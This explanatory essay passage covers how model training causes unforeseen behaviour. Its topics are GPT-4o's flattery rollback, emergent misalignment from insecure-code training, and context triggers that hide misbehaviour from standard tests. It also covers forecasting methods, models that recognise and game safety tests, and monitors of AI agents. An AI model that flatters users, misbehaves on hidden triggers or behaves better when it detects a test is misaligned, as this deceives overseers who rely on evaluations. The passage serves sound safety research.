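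Public use exposed the fault within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It now says it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

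Haste is a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's failure than for Gemini's, since OpenAI had a full review process and used it. The fault was still foreseeable, because the company already knew about the risk and could have built a test for it. But it could not have worked out from the list of changes that this particular combination would cause the problem.

OpenAI's account also allows only a very rough estimate of how often an update causes serious trouble. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five and the other four caused no serious trouble, the observed failure rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.5 to 72 per cent.

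### Training on insecure code

Experiments avoid much of this uncertainty, because researchers can choose the training data and compare the result with a control. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a chatbot on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment.

Their best-known training set consists of programming tasks in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without being asked for flaws or warning about them. After training on these examples, models gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about simple facts and dangerous medical advice.

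*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the controls that helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational models still learned to write insecure code, but the request gave an innocent reason for it, so the bad code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Whatever the misaligned models learned about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into someone's program seems to have mattered too.

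Other teams have reproduced the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o and found more misaligned behaviour on all six of its benchmarks. The rate rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 points on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, and 13.4 points on the team's own alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four model families before training, after training on insecure code, and after the same training on secure code. It asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and found that alignment fell in all four families after the insecure training.

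The effect varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a team that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, after training on insecure code. In its own tests of open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, the models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. This may be partly because a model with a low score has less room to fall. Even so, the same data affected different models differently, so an engineer could know the training data completely and still not know how a particular model would respond to it. This supports the fourth step of the argument better than anything in the Gemini case does.

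A model can also pass the standard tests and misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy. With any mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the team added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code.

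A tester who collected 100 answers to each of eight questions would find at most three bad answers without the reminder and about 178 with it. Collecting more answers to the same questions would hardly help, because the tester needs a different kind of question.

The triggers can be ordinary. Another of the team's training sets contained recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

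Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the educational control and found that GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The original team, several of whom worked on the new paper, had missed this. Their control still shows that an innocent explanation reduces the effect, but not that the training was harmless.

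Gemini's behaviour also depended on wording, since Robertson got white Founding Fathers in one session and no white senators in another. But the comparison is limited because Betley's team trained its models on plainly bad behaviour, whereas Google was pursuing an aim that many people would approve of.

Experiments in which the training was well intended are a closer match. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic, substantially raised their error rates and made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In another, training on a variety of beneficial values made models more inclined to validate whatever the user said.

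### Forecasting side effects before training

A developer who can't deduce the effects of training may still be able to forecast them by taking measurements beforehand. One approach uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in an Anthropic paper in 2025. A persona vector represents a trait, such as sycophancy, as a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers collect some responses that show the trait and others that show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

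v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite)

A developer can then screen a training set by measuring how far its example responses point in the direction v. If the examples point further towards sycophancy than the model's own responses do, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. The developer doesn't have to train the model to do this, but does have to name the trait first. Google could have screened its examples for hostility to a racial group and found nothing, because the fault was that the model didn't take account of history.

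Liu and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether such measurements predict side effects. They took 66 values, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties, from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They trained copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, using two training methods. They then measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios that forced a choice between two values.

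The score for a side effect is the change in a behaviour as a share of the largest change possible in that direction, with a fall counted as negative. If a model acted honestly in 60 per cent of cases, and training it to be kind raised that to 70 per cent, it gained 10 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 0.25. If its honesty fell to 45 per cent instead, it lost 15 of a possible 60 points, for a score of −0.25.

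The team tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were to each other. When they compared written descriptions of the values, the rank correlation with the real side effects was only 0.05. Methods based on activations, which include persona vectors, reached 0.45 at best. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training for kindness might affect honesty more than training for honesty affects kindness, so no method of this kind could have scored much above 0.89.

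A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, the activation methods would correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen side effects about 65 per cent of the time. The written descriptions would do so about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The result for descriptions is the most direct evidence that a purpose does not predict results. A description of a value is much the same as a statement of the developer's aim, and it predicted almost nothing about the other effects. But the test used a small program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not forecasts by experts or a capable language model, so it probably underestimates what a careful reader could foresee from the descriptions.

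This study also avoids the problem of selecting notorious failures, because it measured every pairing of trained and tested value. It can't do the same for sets of trained values, since there are almost 14 million ways to choose six values from 49. The team trained models on 64 of these sets. Models whose values had more similar persona vectors tended to keep to those values better when the conversation already contained a bad answer (a correlation of 0.43). Comparing the values' written descriptions again did not predict this reliably.

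Some side effects are hard to forecast because nothing in the training data looks suspicious. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used sets of examples that had passed screening by people and language models but still taught a model to favour a particular animal, place or politician. To forecast the result, they averaged the untrained model's activations over the examples and added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. For Qwen3-14B, the forecasts compared with the real results as follows:

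| How often the model named | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in three of four cases. Its estimates of the size were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but for Reagan it predicted a mild preference and the tuned model developed an extreme one. It got the direction wrong for New York City, but training on neutral examples also nearly eliminated New York City from the answers, so that change probably had little to do with the hidden bias.

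The forecasts took roughly a fifth as much computing time as a training run on this model. Neither a keyword search nor asking GPT-4o to judge the data detected anything. However, the team tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. If "best" meant closest to the real outcome, the method would do worse for a developer who does not yet know that outcome.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, got more accurate forecasts by answering a narrower question. They trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice on another, such as home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed nearly the same line:

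Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, to take illustrative values, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the repair rate would rise to about 62 per cent.

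The team tested the line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation (R²) in sycophancy and 67 per cent in unsafe advice. The models were sycophantic about as often on new subjects as on the one they were trained on. This fits the behaviour of GPT-4o, which flattered people about nearly everything.

The usual ways of restraining training did not contain the spread of unsafe advice. LoRA, the method Google reportedly used for its prompt rewriter, left the slope of the line almost unchanged. Training only the last three layers of a model produced a shallower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, so the behaviour spread less once the model had learned it well. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy.

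The main limit is that someone has to fit the line for each pair of subjects before using it. A developer could predict how varying the people in pictures of dog walkers would affect pictures of senators, but only after measuring pictures of senators in several earlier models, which would already have revealed the problem.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before any narrow training, and found that these could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This method also depends on having the right test questions. If Gemini's rule was in a hidden instruction, Google's engineers needed none of these methods, because they could have read the instruction and tried it on a few historical prompts.

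### Whether behaviour is harder to check than ability

How hard it is to verify a claim about a model depends largely on whether one example can prove it or it covers every prompt of a certain kind. One good picture showed that Gemini could draw white Founding Fathers, but no single picture could show that "Gemini does not put the wrong people in historical pictures." Claims about ability can also be hard to verify, though people often assume they are easier than claims about behavior. "This model cannot help someone build a weapon" covers every prompt, and a tester who fails to get such help may just have asked badly.

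Gemini's case partly supports the view that developers can check behaviour. The fault appeared on many of the relevant prompts, and anyone could see it in the pictures without special tools. Users complained within days of the launch and had documented the pattern within three weeks. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery even faster.

Users had advantages over a review team. There were many of them, and they typed whatever interested them instead of having to guess what other people would ask for. Once someone had posted an odd picture, others knew what to try. Google's reviewers would have had to think of historical prompts themselves, before anyone had seen a failure.

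A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kinds of prompt it included. If a model produced 300 pictures of mechanics and dog walkers without a failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such prompts was below 1 per cent. They still wouldn't know how it would handle requests for pictures of senators, just as a model's good answers about road trips gave no indication of how it would answer questions about fishing trips.

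Behaviour is also harder to check than mathematical ability because someone has to decide what counts as good behaviour, whereas a maths test has correct answers. OpenAI's users, for example, rated the flattering model highly.

These difficulties mean that verifying behaviour takes more work, but it is still possible. Google and OpenAI could each have found the fault in its system with a few dozen well-chosen prompts.

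### Behaviour and motive

Nothing suggests that Gemini concealed its behavior. It produced the pictures for anyone who asked and often described them as "diverse" in its captions. The extracted instruction did tell the model not to reveal its guidelines, but Google wrote that instruction, and Gemini revealed it anyway. As far as anyone knows, Google's testers would have got the same pictures as the public from the same prompts on the same version, so their problem was finding the right prompts.

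Dubiński and colleagues' models are an intermediate case. They misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data, regardless of who is asking. As a result, they look safe in standard tests and misbehave elsewhere. This resembles concealment, but a model can behave this way without any motive to deceive.

Many newer models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of automated safety tests. In 43 per cent of them, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

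Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

If a model behaves better in situations it classifies as tests, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of 5 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, although the model is just as likely to misbehave in real use. Better prompts would have solved Google's problem, but they solve this one only if the model also classifies them as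 real requests.

A model might notice that a scenario is artificial and still do what it would have done anyway, as Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude, so awareness of a test doesn't prove that the model is hiding something. It matters more how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. cheema argues that Anthropic has published almost no estimate of either, so readers cannot tell how far to discount its safety results.

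A developer can also monitor a model in use instead of relying on tests before the launch. Commonly, a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning, and stops the agent before it does harm. This might catch behaviour that a test-aware model had not shown during testing. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The institute, a research body within the UK government, bases this on its own pre-release tests of leading models. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.
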